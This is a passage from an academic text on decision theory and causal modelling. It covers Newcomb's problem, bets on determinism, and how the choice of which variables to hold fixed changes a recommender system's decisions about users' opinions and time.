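The evidential and functional rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. On a simple reading of the evidential rule, a person should avoid smoking because it would be evidence that she has the gene. Under the functional rule, as under the causal rule, she may smoke, because the gene does not depend on the output of her decision procedure.

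Functional decision theory also has a boundary problem. A function that returns "one box" for a given input does so as a matter of mathematics, so supposing that it returns "both" means supposing something mathematically false. The theory then needs an account of which other mathematical facts would change as a result. For example, if the predictor used only a rough copy of the contestant's procedure, it is unclear whether the copy's output should change too. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general account. Demski and Garrabrant's two robots raise the same difficulty, since whether one robot's choice includes the other's depends on what counts as part of the agent.

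### Determinism and the bet on the past

The causal rule has a similar problem with the laws of nature. If the laws are deterministic, a complete state of the world at one time allows only one history. Suppose such laws hold and Suzie lowers her hand. Her decision affects neither the laws nor the distant past, so the causal rule should hold both fixed while she considers raising it. But no possible world has the same past, the same laws and a raised hand.

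Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, presents the conflict as four plausible claims that cannot all be true of such a world:

1. If she had chosen differently, nothing would have broken the actual laws of nature.
2. If she had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same state.
3. If she had chosen differently, at least something that is actually true would have been false.
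4. Whatever follows from the things that would have been true would also have been true.

Rejecting the third claim would mean accepting that nothing depends on what anyone chooses, which would make deliberation pointless and rule out many scientific explanations. The proposals still taken seriously reject one of the other claims instead.

Arif Ahmed used the conflict to argue against causal decision theory. In his example from *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P. She takes the first by raising her hand and the second by lowering it. P is the claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

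| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand (first bet) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower her hand (second bet) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie believes that determinism is true. She therefore knows that if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she should lower it, and the evidential rule agrees. For a causal theorist who treats P as a settled fact about the distant past with probability p, however, the values are

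raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1,
lower: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

The calculated value of raising her hand is $9 higher whatever p is. She would be choosing a certain loss over a certain gain, because each row of the calculation includes a prize she knows she cannot win or a loss she knows she cannot suffer.

### A small miracle or a different past

The calculation relies on Lewis's way of judging counterfactuals by the most similar possible worlds. The most similar worlds in which Suzie raises her hand match the actual one until shortly before her decision. Then a small miracle occurs, an event that breaks the actual laws, such as the firing of a neuron that did not fire in reality. After that, everything obeys the laws again. P concerns only what the actual laws entail, given the state of the world in 10 million BC, so it keeps its actual truth value in these worlds even though Suzie acts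 differently.

Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that if Suzie had raised her hand, the laws would have held without a miracle and the past would have been different. On his view, the differences would have gone all the way back to the beginning of the universe, though they might have been microscopic. That past would have led to a raised hand, and P would have been false. Raising her hand is therefore worth −$1 and lowering it $1, as Ahmed wants.

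Each account has trouble with bets on whatever it allows to vary. Gallow adapts Ahmed's examples into two decisions that offer the same bets on different claims. Bet *a* pays $10 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Bet *b* pays $1 if the claim is true and $11 if it is false. In one decision, the claim is that no miracle ever occurs, and in the other, that the universe began in a particular state *c*. The agent is certain that the claim is true, so she expects $10 from *a* and $1 from *b*.

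On Lewis's account, an agent who bets on miracles should take *b*. If she takes *a*, she gets $10 but believes that *b* would have brought $11, since taking it would have required a miracle. If she takes *b*, she gets $1 but believes that *a* would have brought nothing. Either way, *b* looks better by $1. Dorr's account avoids this result but leads to the same mistake in bets about the universe's initial state, since it implies that a different choice would have required a different initial state.

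One response, which Dorr gives for bets on the past, is that these situations are too strange for us to trust our judgements about them. Dorr claims only that the past would have been different, not that Suzie's hand causes anything in 10 million BC. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* reports that Ahmed objects to a decision theory that relies on such non-causal dependence. If an agent should let the past vary with her choice without causally influencing it, it is harder to say why she should not let the contents of Newcomb's box vary too.

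### Why a better theory of supposition won't help

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory can get all the cases right if it takes the value of an act to be its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. The evidential rule and most versions of the causal rule value acts this way, so a new account of counterfactuals would not enable those versions of the causal rule to get all the cases right.

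Let D be a deterministic theory that an agent thinks is probably true. In Elga's first case, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies D by lowering her hand, and she only wants to be right. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand. The second case uses a claim H, that the world in 1900 was in a state from which, if D is true, she now raises her hand. She badly wants H to be true and slightly prefers to lower her hand. This is Newcomb's problem with H in place of the full box, so a causal theorist should want her to lower her hand.

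Write P_raise for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P_lower for those on the supposition that she lowers it. The first verdict requires D to be more probable if she raises her hand than not-D is if she lowers it. The second, if it is to hold however badly she wants H, requires H to be at least as probable if she lowers her hand as if she raises it. Two more facts follow from the definition of H. If she raises her hand and D is true, then H is true. If she lowers it and H is true, then D is false. Putting these together gives

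P_raise(D) ≤ P_raise(H) ≤ P_lower(H) ≤ P_lower(not D) < P_raise(D),

which says that a number is smaller than itself. A causal theorist has to give up one of the verdicts or the assumption that an act's value comes from a single set of suppositional probabilities.

### Gallow's way of keeping both

Gallow rejects the fourth claim on the list, so the past and the laws can each stay the same without it following that both do together. Gallow evaluates counterfactuals using a causal model that correctly represents how its variables influence one another. A model with variables for Suzie's choice and for whether there is a miracle has no arrow between them, so a different choice would not have caused a miracle. A second model, with variables for her choice and for how the universe began, also has no arrow between them, so a different choice would not have changed the beginning. The agent therefore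 takes bet *a* in both of Gallow's decisions.

No correct model contains all three variables. Gallow requires a model's variables to be distinct, meaning that they don't overlap. Variables can be distinct only if every combination of their values is possible, and no possible world has the actual beginning, no miracles and a different choice. There is also an independent reason for the requirement. A die roll can be high (4 or more) or low, and odd or even. All four combinations are possible, but the two features still overlap because both depend on which face comes up. A model that treated them as distinct could imply that a die showing 5 would still have landed odd if it had not landed high, although it might have shown 2.

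The drawback is that the theory does not determine what the agent should do when she has to bet on the *conjunction* of the two claims, that no miracle ever occurs and that the universe began in state *c*. No correct model contains the variables needed to work out whether this conjunction would have been true if she had chosen differently. Gallow replies that it is unclear what she should do, because a conjunction can be under someone's control when neither half is. For example, if you leave a coin unflipped, you could not have made it land heads and you could not have made it land tails, but you could have made it land one or the other by flipping it.

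The coin example shows that control over a conjunction can differ from control over its parts. But the agent's situation is only a little less awkward, because she is certain of both claims and therefore certain that *a* will pay $10 and *b* will pay $1. Gallow's proposal avoids a conflict between the past and the laws only by never including both in the same model.

### Kment's mixture of the two rules

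Kment keeps a single background, made up of every fact that the decision does not affect, and changes how the agent uses it. The agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts, and never consider worlds in which they are different. Suzie can raise her hand compatibly with the past and the laws only if they determine that she raises it. On that assumption, P is false and she loses $1. By the same reasoning, lowering it wins her $1.

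When she is unsure whether the unaffected facts determine her choice, Kment's rule combines the two decision theories:

U(A) = w × V(A, if they determine it) + (1 − w) × U(A, if they do not),

where V is the evidential value, the U on the right is the causal value, and w is the probability that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A, given that they are compatible with it. A contestant in Newcomb's problem who is certain that they determine her choice should value one box at $990,000 and two at $11,000. If she is certain that they don't, and thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, she should value them at $500,000 and $501,000.

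In Newcomb's problem, the evidential part dominates even if the contestant thinks determinism is unlikely. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the unaffected facts determine her choice, and that she is as likely to take one box as two, whether or not they do. Each act is compatible with half of that 10% and all of the remaining 90%, so w = 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. Taking one box is then worth about $525,800, and taking two about $475,200. With the other figures unchanged, she should take one box if she gives determinism a probability of about 0.2% or more.

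The rule's recommendation also changes abruptly. If the past gives her a 99.99% chance of choosing as she does, Kment's rule recommends taking both boxes. If the past determines her choice, it recommends taking one. Kment replies that the jump reflects a real change in what she should assume. As long as both acts are compatible with the unaffected facts, she learns nothing about the box by assuming that one of them is compatible. Once only one act is compatible, the assumption identifies which one, and so gives her a lot of information about the forecast.

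Kment's rule can require an agent to deny a theory she believes. Suppose she has to assert or deny a deterministic theory L. She thinks there is a 60% chance that L is true and the past determines that she denies it, a 10% chance that L is true and the past determines that she asserts it, and a 30% chance that L is false and the laws leave her free to do either. She is therefore 70% confident in L. Asserting L is compatible only with the last two possibilities, and given those, she would be right with probability 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%. Denying L is compatible only with the first and the last, and given those, she would be right with probability 0.3 / 0.9 = 33%. The rule therefore favors denying L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it will not convince anyone who thinks that people should bet on what they think is true.

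### What might justify a background

The most natural justification for holding a variable fixed appeals to causal facts, and it works well in ordinary cases. In one of Kment's examples, you decline to buy lottery ticket 17, which then wins in a draw governed by chance. It seems that you would have won if you had bought it. But if the company had used another, identical machine, ticket 17 might not have won. We hold the result of the draw fixed in the first case but not the second because buying a ticket has no effect on the draw, while the choice of machine does. Timing can't explain the difference, since the result comes after the decision in both cases.

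*Decision and foreknowledge*, by Gallow, gives an example that supports the same point. An oracle that can see the future announces that whichever of two gifts you put a sticker on will contain a toy rather than a lump of coal. The announcement may influence your choice, and so be in your causal past, but it also results from your choice. You therefore can't sensibly hold fixed everything in your causal past. You can hold fixed which gift contains the toy, because the sticker doesn't affect that.

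Causal facts matter in deliberation because they determine which facts belong in the background, not because an agent should aim to cause good things. Kment imagines that the world will improve if either you or Mary presses a button, and that Mary will certainly press hers later if you don't press yours. If you press first, you cause the improvement, but this gives you no reason to press, because it would happen anyway. Under determinism, however, the facts an agent cannot affect leave room for only one act, and the causal justification doesn't settle what to do when there are too many facts to hold fixed at once.

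An agent's view of its own freedom could settle what to hold fixed if determinism meant that there was no decision to make. James Joyce has argued that someone facing a version of Ahmed's bet should consider only the possibilities in which determinism is false, since only then does she have a choice. Kment answers with a bet on determinism itself. The first option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. An agent who is almost certain of determinism but ignores it when choosing would take the second option to gain $1, even though she would almost certainly lose $1,000,000.

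An agent also seems able to decide even when the outcome is already determined. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, compares falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. If you fall, you will hit the ground whatever you want, but at the junction, which path you take depends on your beliefs and desires. Schwarz notes that AI researchers apply decision theory to artificial agents while taking for granted that an agent's architecture and inputs make its actions predictable. Treating freedom as this dependence on beliefs and desires helps to identify which acts are options, but it doesn't settle what else would have been different if the agent had taken another one.

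Comparing average payoffs is not a neutral test of decision theories, because the comparison assumes an answer to the question it is supposed to settle. Over many rounds of Newcomb's problem, people who take one box average about $990,000 and people who take both average about $11,000. But this compares people who mostly faced full boxes with people who mostly faced empty ones. Among people whose boxes have the same contents, those who take both always get $1,000 more. *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson, 2024) also argues that the difference in averages shows little, because for almost any two decision theories there are cases in which one predictably does better, and describes a series of choices in which the evidential rule loses.

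Gallow illustrates the same disagreement with two boxes that each hold $100 if a perfect predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 if not. The evidential rule implies that you should be willing to pay up to $90 to take the left box instead of the right. A friend who can see inside knows that both boxes contain the same amount and would think you were wasting money.

Payoffs do give clear guidance on which agent to build. If a designer chooses a program before the predictor examines it, her choice affects the forecast, so she should build one that takes a single box, even under the causal rule. Once the box is full, the program's choice can't affect the forecast. The designer and the program can therefore use the same rule but hold different things fixed, because they choose at different times.

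### Fact, purpose or preference

Part of this dispute is a question about physics, namely whether the past and the laws determine an agent's choice. In Kment's theory, the answer changes what the agent should do. Whether a different choice would have involved a miracle or a different past is less like a factual question. Lewis and Dorr can agree about every event in the history of the universe and still disagree about this, so no experiment could decide between them. Philosophers choose between their accounts by how well each fits our judgements about counterfactuals and bets.

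Newcomb's problem is even harder to resolve by appeal to facts, because two people can agree about every cause, probability and payoff and still disagree about whether to take the second box. They disagree about whether the purpose of a rational choice is to bring about good results or to be the choice one would most like to learn one had made. Facts alone therefore don't determine what to hold fixed, and the demanding standard for a principled boundary fails here too. Given either purpose, though, the facts do determine what to hold fixed in almost every decision, and exceptions such as Ahmed's bets are rare outside philosophy.

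The choice of what to hold fixed is far from arbitrary. Nobody in the dispute defends a set of fixed variables because it makes agents behave in a way its supporters would like. Every proposal is tested against the same cases, and its supporters accept that they must explain or avoid a guaranteed loss. A proposal that failed more of these cases than its rivals would be worse, regardless of what its supporters preferred.

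These decision theories don't help a designer who wants a recommender to ignore its effect on the user's opinion. Suppose that the recommender's choice carries no hidden information about the user and that nobody is predicting it. The causal, evidential and functional rules then all give 9 clicks for political posts and 4.7 for apolitical ones, and so do Lewis's, Dorr's, Gallow's and Kment's ways of handling determinism. They disagree about whether an agent should hold fixed everything its act doesn't cause, but they agree that it should let what its act does cause vary, including the user's opinion.

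## How the choice of variables changes what is held fixed

A designer who wants a recommender to ignore one of its effects, regardless of what decision theory advises, has to say which variable it should hold fixed. The result also depends on which other variables the model contains, so that instruction is incomplete on its own.

### One user, two descriptions

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A platform earns 2 cents for each hour a user spends on news and 3 cents for each hour she spends on music. If x is her daily hours of news and y her daily hours of music, the platform's reward is

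R = 2x + 3y.

She spends 2 hours on news and 3 on music, so R = 13. The recommender is considering an action that would raise x by 1. If it holds y fixed at 3, R rises by 2 to 15, and it takes the action.

Another engineer describes the same user by her hours of news, x, and her total hours on the platform, t = x + y. Substituting t − x for y gives

R = 2x + 3(t − x) = 3t − x.

If the recommender holds t fixed at 5, the extra hour of news lowers R by 1 to 12, and it rejects the action.

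The two engineers have the same information, since anyone can work out t from x and y, or y from x and t. They also make the same forecasts. If the action changes y by d, the first engineer predicts that R changes by 2 + 3d. The second predicts that t changes by 1 + d, so R changes by 3(1 + d) − 1, which is also 2 + 3d. An agent that counts all its effects therefore makes the same choice under either description. Its choice can depend on the description only if it holds something fixed.

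The instruction "count the effect on x and hold everything else fixed" therefore has no definite meaning until someone lists the other variables. Physicists face the same issue with gases, whose heat capacity depends on whether volume or pressure is held fixed.

Total hours is just one possible choice for the second variable. Let w = y + cx, where c is any number. Then R = (2 − 3c)x + 3w, so with w fixed, the extra hour of news changes R by 2 − 3c. A designer who is free to choose c can therefore make this change any number. Setting c to 0 gives the first engineer's answer, setting it to 1 gives the second's, and setting it to 2/3 makes the agent indifferent.

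### What the user's habits settle

One way to choose between the descriptions is to find out what the action does. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) treats each equation in a structural causal model as a distinct mechanism, which an outside action can change without altering the others. If the user listens to 3 hours of music whatever else she does, y has its own mechanism. If she instead puts her phone away after 5 hours, t has its own mechanism. She could also do something in between, and listen to half an hour less music when she spends an extra hour on news.

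| What the user does | y afterwards | t afterwards | Real change in R | Change with y held fixed | Change with t held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to 3 hours of music | 3 | 6 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Stops after 5 hours in total | 2 | 5 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Gives up half an hour of music | 2.5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +2 | −1 |

The platform could run an experiment to find out which row it is in. Holding y fixed gives the right forecast in the first row, and holding t fixed gives it in the second. So separate mechanisms do determine which variable to hold fixed if the purpose is prediction.

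A designer draws a boundary to leave out a real effect, though, because telling the agent to ignore its effect on y makes no difference when the action doesn't affect y. A designer worried about compulsive use would hold t fixed in the first row because the extra news keeps the user on the platform longer. The platform profits from the extra hour of news only because it adds to the user's total time. If that hour replaced an hour of music, the platform would lose a cent.

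The choice of variables also affects the test for an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the user keeps to her music habit and the agent adds the hour of news. Resetting y to the value it would have had without the action leaves R unchanged, so the first engineer finds no incentive to control y. Resetting t in the same way lowers R from 15 to 12, so the second engineer finds an incentive to control t. Both results are correct, but an engineer who used only x and y and tested each variable other than x would not discover that the agent benefits from keeping the user online.

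The example therefore looks more like two boundaries that protect different things than one boundary described in two ways. Someone who knows whether she wants to protect the user's time or taste in music can choose between them. Her choice then meets the modest standard for a principled boundary because it follows from her purpose.

### Tests that a good variable might have to pass

Woodward, whose theory identifies causes by what interventions would change, argued in 2016 that some sets of variables are better than others for causal analysis. According to *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, he treats choosing variables as a problem for scientists as well as philosophers. His criteria include that interventions on a variable should be well defined and that each variable can be set independently of the others.

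The second criterion, *independent fixability*, resembles Gallow's requirement that every combination of the variables' values be possible. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give an example that fails this criterion. A model should not have one variable for whether Martha says hello and another for whether she says hello loudly, because no intervention can make her say hello loudly without saying hello.

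At first this seems to favour the first engineer. Nobody can spend 3 hours on news and only 2 hours in total, whereas hours of news and hours of music seem to vary freely. But a day has 24 hours, so if the user does one thing at a time, she can't spend 20 hours on each. A better pair by this criterion is her total hours t and the share s of them that she spends on news, since any share can go with any total above zero. In these terms,

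R = t(3 − s).

A larger share of news lowers the reward when t is held fixed, and anything that keeps her on the platform longer raises it when s is held fixed. The criterion yields a tidy pair of variables but gives no reason to hold either of them fixed.

A variable might also be worth choosing because it describes something that an action can change locally. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes considers two particles on a line, here at positions 2 and 3. Someone could instead describe them by two mixtures: C, twice the first position plus the second, and D, the first position plus twice the second. Changing one variable in either description changes both variables in the other. At the start, C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Lowering C to 4 while leaving D at 8 means moving both particles, to 0 and 4.

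The positions still seem more natural, for a physical reason. The particles are in different places, so changing C alone would require adjusting one particle instantly according to where the other was, and no signal travels fast enough to do this reliably. Spirtes doubts that this argument helps with most of the variables people study, because gross domestic product and inflation, for example, are not in separate places. The same is true of the user's hours, opinions and moods. People also don't usually know in advance which variable a law, drug or therapy will change by itself.

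An analyst could also look for variables that satisfy the *causal Markov assumption*, which implies that causally unconnected variables are statistically independent. Many methods for learning causes from data rely on this assumption. If the two positions vary independently and by similar amounts, C and D violate it, because they have a correlation of 0.8 although neither causes the other and nothing else causes both. If hours of news and hours of music varied independently across users, x and y would satisfy it, but hours of news and total hours would not, because the total includes the news.

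How much this test narrows the choice depends on the data. Spirtes points out that when the relationships are linear and the variables follow bell curves, infinitely many sets of variables pass. For example, if x and y are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, then their sum u and their difference v = x − y are also independent. In terms of u and v, the reward R is 2.5u − 0.5v. An extra hour of news raises v by 1 if the user keeps to her music habit, and with u fixed this lowers R by 0.5. So a description in which the agent adds the news and one in which it doesn't both pass the test.

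Other distributions provide more information. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) represent data as mixtures of independent components and use this to detect badly defined variables, which can otherwise lead standard methods to false causal conclusions. A platform might learn from such an analysis that its measure of polarisation mixes strong views about policy with dislike of people on the other side. The designer would still have to decide which component to protect before holding "polarisation" fixed.

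Badly chosen variables can also make a simple system look complicated. Spirtes starts with a model in which A affects B but not the reverse, and mixes the two variables as before. In the new description, each variable affects the other. When Spirtes wrote, no known method could learn reliably from data that combined such loops with correlated noise terms. A researcher therefore has a reason to prefer some variables over others, regardless of how she wants an agent to behave. But this reason favors variables that are easy to learn about, which may not be the ones an agent could harm.

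Woodward accepts that the criteria depend on the goals of inquiry but denies that this makes causal claims a matter of taste. These goals are broad aims such as causal explanation or prediction, and once a researcher has adopted one, the system under study determines which variables serve it. *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* puts more weight on practical limits, such as which measurements and modelling techniques are available, and calls this the "tyranny of availability". For example, a platform might hold survey answers fixed because it can't measure opinions. That choice isn't arbitrary, but it reflects the platform's instruments more than its users.

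### Setting total cholesterol

The criterion that interventions be well defined deals with a different fault. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, so diets that have the same effect on total cholesterol can have opposite effects on the heart. Here are the risks in two hypothetical versions of the example:

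| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease, first version | Risk of heart disease, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the first version, "set total cholesterol to medium" is an *ambiguous manipulation*. The risk becomes 10% or 80% depending on how a doctor does it, compared with about 48% in the population that Spirtes and Scheines describe. A randomised trial would measure the result only for whichever diet or drug the researchers used, and wouldn't reveal that another way of reaching the same total would have had a different result.

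In the second version, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk of heart disease, so the effect on that risk is definite, though effects on other things may not be. Spirtes and Scheines add a second disease that 90% of people with high HDL have, compared with 20% of people with low HDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium has no definite effect on that disease.

*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* concludes that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause in a study like the first one, even without confounding factors or random errors. It proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. Whether an action meets this standard can depend on causal facts that the researcher doesn't yet know. Heckerman and Shachter ask whether giving someone a large sum of stolen money,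 and telling her that it is stolen, counts as an intervention on her wealth. It does if she doesn't care where money comes from, but if she is more typical, the gift also affects her happiness directly, so it isn't an intervention on wealth alone.

Total hours, used as the only variable, are ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. A total of 5 hours earns 10 cents if the user spends them all on news and 15 if she spends them all on music. The second engineer avoids this by including x as well. Suppose a third engineer, who also wants to protect the user's time, pairs t with y, so the reward is 2t + y. If the user keeps to her music habit, the action doesn't change y, so with t held fixed it changes R by 0. The second engineer also holds t fixed in the same world, but gets −1. The results differ because the second engineer assumes that an extra hour of news displaces music, while the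 third assumes that there is no extra hour of news.

So a designer who has decided what to protect still has to say what else would be true. Spirtes gives a simple example with two unconnected yes-or-no variables, A and B, and a third, C, that records whether they match. C and either one of the other variables together give a complete description. Changing C while holding A fixed means changing B, and changing C while holding B fixed means changing A. The example is symmetrical, so neither way of changing C is more natural.

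Changing the variables can reverse the recommender's choice. A designer who worries about friendships might tell the recommender to ignore its effect on whether a user and her friend agree about politics. Both would be moderate after apolitical posts, but political posts would polarise the user and not her friend. The recommender therefore has to work out how many clicks political posts would get if the two still agreed.

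| Variable that the model pairs with agreement | What the calculation assumes | Clicks per hundred political posts | Clicks per hundred apolitical posts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's opinion | Both are polarised | 9 | 5 | Political |
| The friend's opinion | Both are moderate | 3 | 5 | Apolitical |

Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective does return a definite score, because the designer must divide the whole state of the world into a delicate part and a robust part. The ambiguity is then in how to divide it. Both designers in the table put agreement in the delicate part and differ only in which opinion they put in the robust part.

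### How much a modeller may decide

Halpern and Pearl accept that causal verdicts depend on the modeller's choices. They study *actual causation*, or whether one particular event caused another, such as whether a dropped match caused last week's forest fire. Someone investigating the fire would normally treat oxygen as part of the background, and in that model oxygen can't be a cause. On Mount Everest, it might be sensible to include oxygen as a variable, and then it can be a cause. Halpern and Pearl call this dependence "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it shifts the argument to which model better represents what people want to reason about.

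Halpern and Hitchcock say that the choice of variables is subjective and that nature provides no uniquely correct set. But once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. For example, a traffic engineer may blame an accident on the design of the road, a sociologist on the nearby pub, and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. They can all be right because they have included different variables, but none of them gets to decide what would have happened on a better road.

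Some philosophers find even this much relativity hard to accept. *Interventionism Defended* reports Michael Strevens's objection that Woodward's theory makes causation relative to a person's perspective, and tries to rebut it. Woodward first defined causes relative to a set of variables and later removed that condition from his most general definition. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the relativity because the theory is meant to provide concepts that are useful for reasoning about how to manipulate things. The dispute has limited bearing on a held-fixed boundary. In the example of news and music, the agent's choice depends on the engineers' variables even though both engineers can agree on everything the action causes.

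Halpern and Hitchcock think subjective choices can be criticised, and they offer some guidelines, including one on how many variables to include. If a causal verdict keeps reversing as a modeller adds variables, a lawyer could fairly object to any one of the models. If the verdict stops changing at some point, that is a strong reason to think the model has enough variables. A designer could test a boundary the same way, by splitting the user's opinion into finer parts and checking whether the recommender's choices change.

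Another guideline is that a variable should have enough values to distinguish the cases that matter to the outcome being modelled. If a stuck door opens only with a solid push, the model needs only a variable for whether the homeowner gives it one. If any push also sets off an alarm, the model must distinguish a normal push from no push. Similarly, a recommender's designer might need only the values "moderate" and "polarised" to predict a user's clicks, but more values to predict whether the user will stop speaking to her family.

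A third example concerns time. A careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, his campfire will start one. If the model has a single variable for "forest fire", he goes camping exactly when there is no fire, and there is a fire exactly when he goes camping, so the equations have no solution. Using separate variables for fires in May and June removes the contradiction. A model with a single variable for the user's opinion has a similar problem, since her opinion influences which posts she sees and the posts influence her opinion. The designer needs one variable for her opinion before she sees the posts, which the recommender may respond to, and another for her opinion afterwards.

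These guidelines rule out a model because its predictions about interventions are false, misleading or incomplete, not because the modeller dislikes its consequences. Many models remain, and Halpern and Hitchcock don't expect the guidelines to narrow the choice to one.

Even when everyone agrees on the variables, the equations can also leave it unsettled what caused what. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the person to survive. Yet the equations have the same form as those for a forest fire that either lightning or a match would have started alone, and people are willing to call both the lightning and the match causes. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a ranking of situations by how normal they are, and consider only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened.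 Since people don't normally poison coffee, the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

They acknowledge that this gives the modeller a dangerous amount of freedom, because a suitable ranking can make any causal claim false. To limit that freedom, they appeal to research on what people treat as normal. In one experiment, a university department allowed its administrative assistants to take pens but not its professors. When an assistant and a professor both took pens, people were more likely to regard the professor's act as a cause of the resulting problem than the assistant's. A designer could similarly abuse the choice of a default action, and an appeal to norms could limit this too. The norms would still be values, but more people than the designer would hold them.

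More recent work drops the assumption that only variables can be held fixed. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) say, roughly, that A caused B if there is some true statement C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C still true. In one of their examples, gender affects loan decisions through salary and through prejudice about who repays loans. Someone who considers only the effect through salary legitimate can isolate it by holding perceived reliability at its actual value.

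Halpern and Pass's definition depends on the language, which determines which statements are available as C. In a language that can describe both music and total hours, "she listens to 3 hours of music" and "she spends 5 hours on the platform" are both true, and either could serve as C. The definition only requires that some suitable statement exists, but an agent ranking its actions needs to know which one to use, so a richer language makes its problem harder.

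### When a coarse model agrees with a detailed one

*Causal abstraction* gives an exact test of whether a coarse variable such as total cholesterol is a fair summary of more detailed ones. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a definition in 2017, and Beckers and Halpern proposed stricter ones in 2019. Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks.

The definition needs two things. The first is a map τ that turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, for example by adding x and y to get t. The second is a rule ω that matches each permitted intervention on the detailed model with an intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

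τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model.

Intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening, so the two operations must commute. If the results are uncertain, both orders must give the same probability distribution.

Suppose news and music both earned 3 cents an hour. The detailed model would be R = 3x + 3y, and the coarse model R = 3t would meet the condition. Setting x to 5 and y to 0, setting x to 0 and y to 5, and setting t to 5 would all give 15 cents. With the original rates, the first intervention gives 10 cents and the second gives 15. Both correspond to setting t to 5, so no equation that gives R from t alone can match both results. Total cholesterol meets the condition for heart disease in the second version of Spirtes and Scheines's example but fails it in the first. If the model also has to cover the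 disease that depends on HDL, total cholesterol fails the condition in both versions.

Whether a variable passes depends on which interventions are permitted. In the first version of the cholesterol example, suppose the only available diets change LDL, and everybody's HDL is low. A low total then always means a 40% risk and a medium total an 80% risk, so total cholesterol passes. Beckers and Halpern's strictest definition avoids this dependence by covering all potential interventions, not just a permitted list.

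This rules out many bad summaries, but it doesn't settle which of the first two engineers' descriptions to use. The descriptions translate into each other without loss, so every intervention in one has an exact counterpart in the other. For example, setting x while leaving y alone becomes setting x and t together. Requiring each new variable to summarise its own separate group of old ones doesn't help, because that favours whichever description someone started with. If the old variables are x and y, the second engineer's description fails because x and t both depend on the old x. If the old variables are x and t, the first engineer's description fails for the same reason, since y is t − x.

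The condition also doesn't determine how coarse a model should be, since a detailed model and several summaries of it may all meet it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, finds a similar gap in Woodward's account of explanation. Depending on how one reads it, the account either gives no basis for preferring a high-level explanation to a low-level one or supports choosing explanations so general that they are almost empty.

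The coarsest useful model of the original recommender contains only posts and clicks. It predicts the same number of clicks as the detailed model for either kind of post, so it is a perfect abstraction for every intervention on posts. But it has no variable for the user's opinion, so a designer has no arrow from posts to opinion to cut. The model would need that variable if it also had to match the detailed model for interventions on opinion, but only someone who already cared about opinion would have a reason to require this.

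## Specifying the boundary in a model the agent has learned

A designer who wants to protect users' opinions can draw a diagram with a node for opinion and cut the arrow that leads to it from the posts. A trained recommender has no such node. It turns a user's browsing history into a long list of numbers, called activations, and uses them to choose posts, but the numbers that represent the user's opinion aren't labeled. The designer can look for opinion among the activations and hold it fixed there, or define the boundary by something that doesn't depend on what the network has learned, such as a length of time or a piece of hardware.

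Networks form recognisable categories without labels, though not always the ones a person would choose. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, compared two early language models, ELMo and BERT. They trained a classifier on each model's activations to tell names, dates and numbers from other phrases, and let it sort the names, dates and numbers into its own groups. The classifier put people in a separate group when trained on ELMo, but grouped them with countries, cities and nationalities when trained on BERT. A designer who wanted an agent to ignore its effect on people would have found a ready-made variable for people in ELMo but not in BERT.

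### What observations leave open

Opinion is a latent variable, meaning that the network has to infer it from what it observes. Suppose a recommender sums up each user with two latent variables, the strength of her political views, p, and her boredom, b. The two are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. As with hours of news and music, their sum and difference are then independent too. A second recommender could therefore use

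u = (p + b) / √2 and v = (p − b) / √2,

and it would predict every click as well as the first.

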